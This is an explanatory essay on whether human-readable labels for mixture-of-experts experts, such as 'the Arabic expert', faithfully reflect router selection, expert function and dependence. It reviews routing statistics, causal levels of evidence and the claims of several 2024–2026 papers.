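# Are explanations of mixture-of-experts routing faithful to what the model does?

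## How mixture-of-experts routing works and what an explanation of it claims

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. The design has become common in large language models because it lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per word. Mixtral 8x7B, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues described in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them at a time. Command A+, which Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria examined in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), has 218 billion and uses 25 billion.

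Running a mixture-of-experts model produces a record of which experts processed which words, and researchers have been quick to name experts based on the patterns they see, such as the Arabic expert, the legal expert, or the expert that closes brackets in LaTeX (a typesetting language). Such a name is a routing explanation, a human-readable statement of why text goes to an expert or what the expert does with it. The explanation may describe the model's computation, or it may only fit the examples someone looked at. To tell which, one has to know how the model works and what the name implies about it.

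### From token to expert

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a list of numbers, its hidden state (4,096 numbers in Mixtral), and the model passes that list through a stack of layers. A standard layer has two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state on its own. Neither step overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what was there before. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write it as

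$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$. The consequence to keep in mind is that a feed-forward component can influence the model's prediction only through what it adds to this sum.

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ of them side by side. A small component in front, the router, decides which ones run. Its usual form, as Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) set it out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, is a single linear map, $s = Wx + b$, which turns the hidden state $x$ into one score per expert. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-k selection), runs those, and skips the others entirely. It then converts the winning scores into gate weights, multiplies each selected expert's output by its gate weight, and adds up the results:

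$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the vector that expert $i$ computes, $g_i(x)$ is its gate weight, and $y$ is the update added to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router gives them scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 for some token. With $k = 2$, A and B run. The gate weights come from a softmax over those two scores, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, the total is 11.87 and the gate weights are about 0.62 and 0.38. The layer's output is $0.62\,E_A(x) + 0.38\,E_B(x)$. C and D contribute nothing, and the output would have been the same if C had scored 1.4, just below B's score.

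That calculation renormalises the gate weights by taking the softmax over only the two winning experts, as Mixtral does. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives a formula that takes the softmax over all the experts before selection. With that formula, the same four scores yield gate weights of 0.51 for A and 0.31 for B, and the remaining 0.18 goes unused. The ratio of A to B is unchanged, but the update is smaller. Yoon and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues both study the open models OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b but give different general formulas, so at least one of the formulas is a simplification. It is therefore safer to check the code before comparing gate weights across models.

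A gate weight is also an incomplete measure of an expert's contribution, because the contribution depends on the length of the expert's output too. Suppose that in the example A's output is a vector of length 0.1 and B's is a vector of length 3. After weighting, A adds a vector of length 0.06 to the residual stream and B adds one of length 1.13, about eighteen times as long, even though A has the higher gate weight. Herbst and colleagues note that selection only gives an expert the opportunity to process a token, since its output may be close to zero. They therefore measure an expert's activity by the length of its weighted output, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$.

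Real models do this on a much larger scale. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts and selects 8 in each layer for every token, so a single token uses 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. Experts are numbered separately in each layer, so expert 12 in one layer has no special connection to expert 12 in the next.

Many models add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. A record of the router's choices therefore omits them, although they may contribute much of the layer's output. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, has two shared experts and 64 ordinary ones, and its router selects six of the ordinary experts for each token.

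The other complication comes from training. Lasy and colleagues explain that, without intervention, a model tends to collapse onto a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers usually counter this with load balancing, a training pressure that spreads tokens evenly across the experts based on aggregate usage, regardless of what the tokens mean. Yoon and colleagues point out that the ordinary training signal scores only the route the model executed. The router therefore gets no direct feedback on whether an unselected expert would have done better on a given token. So it is risky to read each choice as a judgement that the selected expert suits the token best.

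### What the record contains and what people add

Some statements about routing are true by construction. In the worked example, experts A and B ran, C and D did not, the gate weights were 0.62 and 0.38, and each selected expert added a particular vector. Software can print all of this, so nobody has to infer it. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) calls routing "directly observable" for this reason, which is correct for expert numbers and gate weights.

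A person or, increasingly, another language model adds the label "Arabic" after looking at text, since the word doesn't appear in the printout. In Herbst and colleagues' procedure, a language model received 20 passages in which an expert was highly active, along with the tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence hypothesis about the expert's role. These hypotheses can be very specific. According to them, expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B closes LaTeX environments, and expert 12 in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to Iranian administrative geography.

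A short label such as "the Arabic expert" also implies that each expert handles one topic. Lasy and colleagues call this the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis and contrast it with a Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, in which an expert serves a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. Text contains far more kinds of thing than a layer has experts, so under either hypothesis different kinds must share an expert. The hypotheses differ on whether the kinds that share an expert resemble one another. If they don't, the label "Arabic" may be accurate but describe only one of many unrelated features the expert serves.

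### Four claims in one label

Even with that settled, a label can assert quite different things about the computation.

| Claim | What "the Arabic expert" then means |
|---|---|
| Selection | The router picks this expert because the text is Arabic. |
| Function | Once picked, the expert computes something specific to Arabic, such as the right ending for a verb. |
| Dependence | The model's handling of Arabic gets worse without this expert. |
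| Exclusivity | The expert works on Arabic and little else, and other tasks do not need it. |

People who use such labels do not always say which of these claims they mean, so a reader can easily believe all four. None of them guarantees the others, as a few invented cases show.

A router could respond to Arabic script by sending every Arabic token to one expert whose output is always close to zero. The selection claim would be true, but the expert would have no significant function, exclusive or shared, and removing it would barely change the model's output.

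An expert might supply the correct ending for every Arabic verb it processes, while the router selects it for tokens that follow a line break in any language. It might also do something else useful in English text. If two other experts supplied the same Arabic endings, the model would still get them right without this one. Only the function claim would then be true of this expert.

A model can also depend on an expert for Arabic when neither the routing nor the expert's computation is specific to Arabic. Suppose a model's tokeniser cuts Arabic and Finnish words into many fragments, the router responds to those fragments, and one expert helps to join them. Removing that expert would severely damage the model's Arabic and Finnish, but an experimenter who tested only Arabic would get what looked like strong evidence of an Arabic expert.

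It is harder to construct an example in which only exclusivity holds. Suppose the Arabic comma (،) appears only in the Arabic passages of the training text, and the router picks a certain expert on that comma. The expert's only function is to mark the end of a clause. It is used only on Arabic, and no other task needs it. But if someone pastes the comma into an English sentence, the router still picks the expert, so it is responding to the comma and not the language. Marking the end of a clause is not specific to Arabic either, and if other experts can also do it, removing this one does not hurt the model's performance.

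Published results show the same distinctions. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) found that removing seven of a token's eight selected experts in early and middle layers of OLMoE had little average effect on the model's predictions, so the predictions did not depend much on most of the selected experts. Herbst and colleagues measure specialisation separately for the tokens an expert receives and the tokens its output promotes, because an expert that closes brackets may receive text on any subject and still promote the same few symbols. In Command A+, Salomone and colleagues found that one group of experts, the Arabic one, passed their test for a separate module, while removing most other groups did real damage that extended beyond the group's supposed speciality.

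The claim that matters depends on how someone wants to use the label. Engineers prune experts whose routing statistics suggest that they do little, which is safe only if the model does not depend on those experts. Others use labels to steer models. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites work that identifies language-specific experts from routing patterns and uses them to improve performance in low-resource languages. This requires the experts to affect how the model handles the language, whether or not they also do other things.

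Auditing requires the strongest claims about routing. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* looks for signs in routing of how a model processes harmful requests. To conclude that nothing harmful was going on because some "harmful-content expert" was inactive, an auditor would need to know both that the expert responds to harmful content and that no other expert could do the same work. The second requirement goes beyond even the exclusivity claim, which concerns only what this expert does.

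### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be wrong on all four counts and still convince people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were confusing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

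The distinction has an awkward consequence for anyone who evaluates explanations by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness: a person who could see whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need it. Show a linguist 20 passages and the label "Arabic expert", and the linguist's agreement establishes that the passages are in Arabic. It establishes nothing about the router. (A person may of course judge the results of an experiment on the model. The objection is to judging the explanation by reading it.)

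An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and perform better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

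They also warn against assuming that some architectures are interpretable by nature, an assumption that is easy to make about mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues conclude that these models are "inherently interpretable at the expert level". The architecture gives researchers convenient units to study, but the names they give those units may still be wrong. Herbst and colleagues themselves advise treating expert labels as tentative summaries and checking them by ablation (removing an expert's contribution during a run to see what changes) and on unfamiliar kinds of text.

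Jacovi and Goldberg think a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness is hopeless, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so will always be wrong on some inputs. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, across models and tasks or across regions of the input. This seems the only workable standard for expert labels, since a label compresses a network with millions of parameters into one sentence. "The Arabic expert" might be a fair description of the passages where an expert contributes most and a poor one of everything else it processes. But unless the researcher fixes the region before running the test, a defender of the label can always narrow the claim to a smaller region where it still holds.

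There is also no agreed way to measure how faithful an explanation is. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, their conclusions can vary with the task and the model, and validation remains an open problem. Routing is easier to assess in one respect, because the computation in a mixture-of-experts layer is the short piece of arithmetic above, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg had to ask what a model's "reasoning process" is. A label is faithful to the degree that it matches what that arithmetic does with the model's actual weights.

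### Association, intervention and counterfactual

To judge whether an explanation matches what the model does, researchers need a way to rank evidence. The usual one comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose paper *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels.

The lowest of Pearl's three levels is association, which is what seeing one thing tells us about another. For example, sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. This is written $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of $y$ given that we observe $x$. The second level, intervention, concerns what happens if someone changes something, such as a shop doubling its price. Pearl writes $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the simplest case, where $do(x)$ means that we set $x$ ourselves. We can't work this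 out from old sales data, because customers may also have reacted to whatever caused earlier price rises. The top level, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a case that has already occurred, such as whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin I took. This is written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that $y$ would have occurred under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred.

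Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so no amount of data from lower levels is enough.

For the Arabic expert, an association would be the finding that most tokens it receives are Arabic. An intervention would be to block the expert, run the model on a thousand Arabic sentences, and compare the errors with those of the intact model. A counterfactual question would be whether the model, having got a verb wrong in one particular sentence, would have got it right if expert C had run instead of expert B.

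Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the scale to research on the insides of language models, using refusal as an example. If a model's internal activations predict whether it will refuse a request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that effect for the conditions tested, but may not claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues place automatically written descriptions of a model's features on the lowest level, even when a description correctly predicts where the feature will be active in new text, because the prediction does not confirm what the feature does. Descriptions of experts that pass only this kind of test belong on the same level.

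The four claims sit at different levels of this scale. Dependence is by definition a claim about an intervention. Selection sits a level above counting, since the claim includes the word "because". In the Arabic comma example, finding out what the router was responding to requires moving the comma into English text. Function can be partly observed, since anyone can read off the vector that an expert adds without disturbing the model, but finding out what the vector does after thirty more layers have processed it takes an intervention. Exclusivity needs an intervention for every other task that the expert might serve, so the evidence for it covers only the tasks someone thought to try.

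Counterfactuals are easier to test in a model than in medicine. Pearl notes that we cannot re-run an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have done without it. A model can process the same token twice with the same weights and different experts, and Yoon and colleagues do this by swapping one route for another and recomputing everything downstream. Yet Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The two positions are probably compatible, because a re-run shows only what the model would have produced for this token with a different route. It can't show, for example, what the model would have produced had it not treated the text as Arabic, because nobody knows which change to the hidden state would have that effect and no other.

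## What routing counts show about experts

The evidence for a label such as "the Arabic expert" usually starts with counting. Researchers run the model on text sorted by subject or language and look for experts that received more of one kind of text than chance would explain. Counting takes little compute and can cover every expert in a model, but different ways of counting can give very different impressions of the same expert.

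### Ways of measuring specialisation

The simplest routing statistic is the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert:

$$p(e \mid d) = \frac{\text{tokens of domain } d \text{ sent to expert } e}{\text{all tokens of domain } d}$$

If a router that selects $k$ of $N$ experts per token ignored the domain and used all experts equally, each expert would receive $k/N$ of the tokens. That is 25% in Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8 experts, and 12.5% in OLMoE-1B-7B, which selects 8 of 64. Some researchers, including Jiang and colleagues in their analysis of Mixtral, count assignments instead of tokens. Each token in Mixtral produces two assignments, so their uniform rate is 1/8. Comparing a share of tokens with a uniform rate for assignments would overstate every expert's use relative to uniform by a factor of $k$.

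Domain specialisation is researchers' term for a departure from the uniform rate. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced OLMoE-1B-7B, lists domain and vocabulary specialisation among four properties specific to mixture-of-experts models. To measure vocabulary specialisation, one can calculate the same kind of share for a single vocabulary entry, such as the fraction of all occurrences of "ed" that go to one expert.

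Unfortunately, the term also has another meaning. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) uses it for the normalised entropy of the mix of tokens an expert receives. With $V$ entries in the vocabulary, the usual formula is

$$H_e = -\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_{v} p(v \mid e)\,\log p(v \mid e)$$

This measure is 0 if the expert receives only one distinct token and 1 if it receives every token in the vocabulary equally often, so lower values mean more specialisation. Even a randomly chosen expert would score below 1, because ordinary text consists largely of a few common words. In that paper's models, which have 256 experts, the average was 0.330 with a router based on cosine similarity and 0.366 with a standard router. But the two routers scored about the same on the paper's measures of semantic specialisation, so a narrower vocabulary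 did not bring a narrower range of meanings.

A raw share also has trouble with experts that are popular everywhere. Wang and colleagues describe several studies that found a compact group of experts handling most of the routing in every domain. Such an expert would have a high share of Arabic tokens, and of everything else. Lift corrects for this by dividing by the expert's overall share:

$$\text{lift}(e,d) = \frac{p(e \mid d)}{p(e)} = \frac{p(d \mid e)}{p(d)}$$

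The two forms are equal by Bayes' rule. Lasy and colleagues use the second, which they call "expert routing preference". It is the fraction of an expert's tokens that come from a domain, divided by that domain's fraction of the corpus. A lift of 1 means that the domain makes up the same fraction of the expert's tokens as it does of the corpus.

Lift deals with one domain at a time, and somebody has to choose the domains. Herbst and colleagues try to avoid both limitations. They group the model's output embeddings, the vectors it uses to score each possible next token, into clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm. They repeat this with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. With 5,000 clusters, one contains "bee", "bees" and "honey".

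For each expert $i$, let $P_i(c)$ be the fraction of its tokens that fall in cluster $c$, and let $Q(c)$ be the average of those fractions over all the experts in the layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P_i \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_i + Q)$$

$$D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}$$

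The score is 0 when an expert receives the same mix as the layer average and approaches 1 when its tokens come from clusters that the rest of the layer almost never receives.

An expert that processed only a few hundred tokens will differ from the average by luck. Herbst and colleagues therefore add a null baseline, the result one would expect if there were no specialisation at all. They simulate a random expert that draws the same number of tokens, $n_i$, from the layer's average mix, and calculate its expected score:

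$$\hat{S}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{JSD}(\hat{P}_{B_i} \,\|\, Q)\right], \qquad \text{counts of } B_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(n_i, Q)$$

Here JSD is the same divergence as above, and $\hat{P}_{B_i}$ is the mix the simulated expert $B_i$ drew. They subtract $\hat{S}_i$ from the real score and report the difference.

### A lift of four

Suppose a corpus contains a million tokens, of which 20,000 are Arabic. An expert receives 5% of all the tokens (50,000), including 20% of the Arabic ones (4,000). Its lift for Arabic is 20% divided by 5%, or 4.

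Only 4,000 of the 50,000 tokens this expert processed (8%) are Arabic, even though it looks like an Arabic expert. The other 16,000 Arabic tokens, 80% of the total, were not routed to it.

The label is still informative, because knowing which tokens are Arabic helps predict which ones this expert will receive. But it describes the expert's work poorly, because it leaves out 92% of the tokens. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about experts that fire often on Spanish, saying that Spanish will be a small fraction of what such an expert does over a broader range of text.

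The same expert looks much less unusual by its divergence score. If the text is divided into two clusters, Arabic and everything else, and the layer's average expert receives 2% Arabic, then $P = (0.08, 0.92)$, $Q = (0.02, 0.98)$, and the score is about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lift is a ratio, so it can be large for a domain that makes up little of the expert's input. The divergence also depends on how much of that input is unusual, which is very little here.

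### Three reports from 2024

Jiang and colleagues counted expert assignments in Mixtral on subsets of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, at the first, middle and last of the model's 32 layers. The distributions were very similar for physics and mathematics papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of artificially generated problems, had a slightly different distribution. The researchers had expected to find experts for particular subjects.

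The patterns that did appear looked more like syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went through the same expert even though it involved multiple tokens, and indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. Random routing would give a token and its successor the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time. The actual rate was about 14% in the first layer and between 24% and 28% in the middle layer, depending on the data subset.

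*OpenMoE* (2024) went further and concluded that routing depended on the identity of the token. It trained a family of open models with 32 experts per layer and compared routing across text sources, programming languages, natural languages and individual tokens. Routing differed little between text sources, although code went slightly more often to expert 21 and books to expert 10. It was also similar across four programming languages. It differed more between natural languages in a parallel corpus of TED talks in 12 languages, where both written forms of Chinese went more often to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean to expert 14.

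A parallel corpus suits this comparison because the subject matter stays the same while the language changes. But it can't separate the effect of language from the effect of vocabulary, because tokens from different languages usually have different vocabulary entries in OpenMoE. So the researchers looked at single tokens. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The tokens "can", "will" and "would" tended to go to expert 31, and "have", "has" and "had" to expert 30. *OpenMoE* calls this pattern context-independent specialisation.

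*OLMoE*, by contrast, reported domain specialisation in a model with 64 experts per layer. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of text from different domains activating markedly different sets of experts.

In two smaller experiments, specialisation varied with the routing method, which makes it harder to treat this as a disagreement about mixture-of-experts models in general. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found no topic specialisation when the router chose experts for each token, and weak topic specialisation when it chose them for a whole sequence. A sequence-level router with frozen weights produced much the same assignments as a learned one, so some of the pattern did not require training the router. *ReMoE* (2024) compared two small models with eight experts each. Most experts in the standard model received a roughly uniform share of every domain.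 In the other model, whose router can vary how many experts it activates, one expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from ArXiv, GitHub and StackExchange.

### What later work made of the disagreement

By 2026 researchers had suggested a reason the earlier models differed. Wang and colleagues attribute Mixtral's lack of specialisation to upcycling, in which developers build the experts from copies of a trained ordinary network. *OpenMoE* had earlier suggested the same cause, after finding context-independent routing in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. The explanation is plausible, since experts that start as copies would be less likely to diverge, but it depends on an inference about how Mistral trained the model.

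Wang and colleagues also disagree with *OpenMoE* about whether context affects routing. They put the word "apple" into an everyday passage and a programming passage and compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected. The overlap was high in the first layer and shrank in later ones. The pattern was similar for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts. This is expected because each attention step mixes more of the surrounding text into the hidden state that the router reads.

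Lasy and colleagues counted which experts each of many tokens usually went to, and then tried to predict routing on other text from the token alone. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the fraction of predicted selections that were right with the fraction of real selections that they predicted.

| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | Token alone (F1) | Token and the one before it (F1) |
|---|---|---|
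| 4 | 0.472 | 0.535 |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| 12 | 0.296 | 0.356 |
| 16 | 0.343 | 0.406 |
| 20 | 0.369 | 0.411 |

Each expert in this model processes about one token in eight, so always predicting "selected" would score about 0.22. Token identity therefore has a real influence on routing in layer 4 but a weak one by layer 12, where a classifier using the hidden state instead scored 0.730. In layer 11 of OLMoE-1B-7B, prediction from the token alone scored 0.564, so the influence of token identity also differs between models.

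Wang and colleagues believe that *OpenMoE* saw no such change with depth because its models had too little training. I don't know of a test of this, but *OpenMoE* also found that the routing of individual tokens settled very early and hardly changed afterwards, even when the researchers cut code from 52% to 20% of the training data and changed the training objective. If the router stops changing that soon, it isn't obvious that more training would produce a change with depth. OLMoE-1B-7B's routing settled more slowly. After 40% of its training, up to about 80% of its expert choices matched the final model's.

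Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis of subject matter with gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile and an early, a middle and a late layer. Some experts had strong spikes on GitHub or ArXiv, but the lift values across all experts and subsets clustered tightly around 1. If each subset had its own dedicated experts, most values would be close to 0 and a few would be very high (up to 8 for an expert with an average load, which receives an eighth of all tokens). Lasy and colleagues concede that this only rules out specialists whose domains match the Pile's subsets. Experts might still specialize in domains that include parts of several subsets.

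Herbst and colleagues think both camps were partly wrong, and that experts perform narrow tasks within a domain. Their main evidence is the divergence score, calculated separately for received and promoted tokens. These are their scores for three experts in OLMoE-1B-7B:

| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
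| Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Completes role-playing-game terms | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Detects fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Counting the tokens an expert receives can miss the context they appear in. The game expert mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so its score for received tokens is low, but it receives them in passages about games. A score based on token identity cannot reflect this, because "and" is the same token whatever the passage is about.

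Herbst and colleagues argue that broad domain experts would score highly with 10 clusters, whereas the scores for promoted tokens in late layers are much higher with 5,000. I put less weight on this increase than they do. Splitting a cluster can never reduce the divergence, so finer clusters should raise the scores of almost any expert. The low scores with 10 clusters are better evidence, but only if those clusters correspond to subjects. The one example they give is a cluster of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", which don't share a subject. An expert that specializes in biology could score poorly on clusters like that.

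### How counts mislead

Expert 21 in *OpenMoE* could easily have been mislabelled as a code and mathematics expert. It received a large share of both, but its top tokens included "=", "and" and the line break, which the paper describes as more frequent in those domains.

This effect can be large. Suppose a router sends one expert 90% of line breaks and 5% of all other tokens, in both code and prose. If line breaks make up 15% of code tokens and 3% of prose tokens, the expert receives 17.8% of the code and 7.6% of the prose. Its share of code is more than twice as high only because code has more line breaks. Comparing the same token in different domains, as Wang and colleagues did with "apple", removes this problem.

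The mix of text in the corpus matters just as much. The expert with a lift of 4 receives 20% of Arabic tokens and about 4.7% of the rest. A researcher might test it on a corpus that is half Arabic to get enough examples. If those routing rates stayed the same, Arabic would rise from 8% of the expert's tokens to 81%, while the lift would fall from 4 to 1.6. Neither figure means much unless the researcher also reports the composition of the corpus.

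Domain labels can be hard to interpret because the Pile's subsets are sources, and each source combines a subject with a format and a style. When one expert in *ReMoE* receives most of ArXiv, GitHub and StackExchange, the common factor could be technical subject matter or symbols such as brackets and backslashes. Routing can also differ between reading a prompt and generating a response. In later layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues found that an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model read them. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question, which counts from prompts alone would not have shown.

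Averaging over layers can also hide specialisation. Token identity predicts routing much better in layer 4 of gpt-oss-20b than in layer 12, and a single average would describe neither layer accurately. Averaging the counts for "expert 12" across layers is worse, because the experts with that number in different layers are unrelated. Reporting only one layer can miss differences between layers. *OpenMoE* shows its third mixture-of-experts layer by default because the others looked similar, which was reasonable for that model but would have been misleading for gpt-oss-20b.

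A convincing pattern is also weaker evidence when someone searched many experts to find it. Checking each of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts against 12 languages gives 73,728 combinations. If chance alone produced a convincing pattern once in a thousand combinations, there would be about 74 of them. This is why Lasy and colleagues' plot of every expert and subset is more informative than the handful of spikes they also show. A researcher who picks the most striking expert should count again on fresh text, where a pattern that arose by chance will usually disappear.

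The random baseline of Herbst and colleagues only partly helps with this. It gives the average score of an unspecialised expert, but the highest score among thousands of such experts would be well above average. The baseline also draws each token independently, whereas real tokens come in documents about one subject, and Jiang and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens often share an expert. Real counts therefore probably vary by chance more than the simulated ones do.

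### Which claims counts can support

A careful count can establish part of the selection claim. If an expert's lift for Arabic is 4 on a corpus of known composition and stays high on fresh text, the router's choices vary with something that accompanies Arabic. The count alone doesn't identify the cause, because the script, the punctuation or the subject matter of the Arabic passages could each produce the same count. Comparing identical tokens in different contexts can narrow down the possibilities.

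Routing counts cannot establish what an expert computes or whether the model needs it, because the router chooses before any expert in its layer runs. If someone set all the weights of the supposed Arabic expert to zero and ran the same text through the model again, the counts for that layer would be exactly the same, even though the expert would now contribute nothing.

Routing counts can be stronger evidence against a claim that an expert handles only one language than for it. If 92% of an expert's tokens come from languages other than Arabic, the expert is unlikely to work almost exclusively on Arabic, though its output on those tokens could in principle be close to zero. An expert that receives only Arabic tokens in a test might still receive other languages when given different text.

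## Why a false explanation can fit the routing data

A router filled with random numbers could give an expert a lift of 4 for Arabic that holds up on fresh text. Such a figure therefore doesn't show that the router has learned to recognise Arabic or that training has matched the expert to the language, although many people would conclude both. Wang and colleagues provide most of the theory needed to explain how a random router can produce this result, but they claim more for the theory than it proves.

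### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Because the router's scores are $s = Wx + b$, the scores of two tokens with hidden states $x_i$ and $x_j$ differ by $W(x_i - x_j)$. It follows that

$$\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert W \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector. If $W$ can at most double a vector's length, and two hidden states are 0.01 apart, their lists of scores are at most 0.02 apart.

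Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues refines this. Hidden states lie mostly along a limited number of directions, and it doesn't matter how far $W$ would stretch a vector in a direction that tokens hardly use. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that account for most of the hidden states' length. Then

$$\lVert Wx_i - Wx_j \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x_i - x_j) \rVert + \lVert W(I - \Pi)(x_i - x_j) \rVert$$

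The first term multiplies the router's strongest response to the main directions by the distance between the tokens along them. The second accounts for the remaining difference. The proof splits $x_i - x_j$ into those two parts and applies the triangle inequality.

Wang and colleagues call this bound tight, but in their check on DeepSeek-V2-Lite the actual differences in score were far below it, so their plots are better evidence than the bound. In the middle layers of five models, pairs of tokens with nearly identical hidden states had nearly identical scores. Among 100 passages of web text and 100 of mathematics, those with similar average hidden states also used similar experts. Two passages from the same collection usually had more similar hidden states than a web passage and a mathematical one.

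That is enough to produce domain statistics. If Arabic tokens have similar hidden states, a linear map will tend to send them to the same experts. The inequality holds even if $W$ has learned nothing, which would explain why, in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, a frozen router gave sequences much the same assignments as a learned one.

With a random router, the label "Arabic expert" could still be right in a limited sense, because translating the text would change the route. But the high lift would come from the distinctive hidden states of Arabic text, so it would not show that training had matched the expert to the language.

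### "Necessary and sufficient"

Wang and colleagues go further in their abstract and call hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage. The inequality doesn't show necessity, which would mean that tokens with similar scores must have similar hidden states. It limits how far apart the scores can be when hidden states are close, but sets no minimum difference when hidden states are far apart.

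In any realistic router, two tokens can have very different hidden states and still get identical scores. For example, if a router turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, at least 1,984 independent directions in the hidden state have no effect on any score, and tokens can differ enormously along those directions. In the plots, pairs of tokens with distant hidden states sometimes have very different scores and sometimes very similar ones, which gives the cloud of points a triangular shape. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that tokens with different hidden states can activate similar experts.

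The claim is true if it means only that two tokens can't get different scores unless their hidden states differ, since the hidden state is the router's only input. But this weaker claim is just the contrapositive of the sufficiency claim.

The error matters for labels because people tend to assume that tokens sent to the same expert have something in common. Their hidden states may be similar only along the few directions that affect the router's scores. The expert receives the whole hidden state, including the parts that don't affect those scores, so its outputs for two tokens with identical scores can be quite different.

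### Near-ties

Sufficiency also needs a qualification, because the inequality concerns scores and the model selects experts by rank. Suppose a layer with $k = 2$ gives experts A to D scores of 2.00, 1.00, 0.99 and 0, so A and B run. If B's score falls by 0.01 and C's rises by 0.01, the new list of scores is only about 0.014 from the old one in Euclidean distance, but C replaces B, which had 27% of the gate weight. If C had started at 0.20, the same change would not have altered the selection.

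Call the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected score $m$. To change the selection, some unselected expert has to make up at least $m$ on a selected one, and this requires the list of scores to move by at least $m/\sqrt{2}$. Two tokens are therefore certain to get the same experts only if

$$\lVert W \rVert \, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $m$ is the gap for either token. In the example $m$ is 0.01, so the guarantee fails once the scores can move by 0.007.

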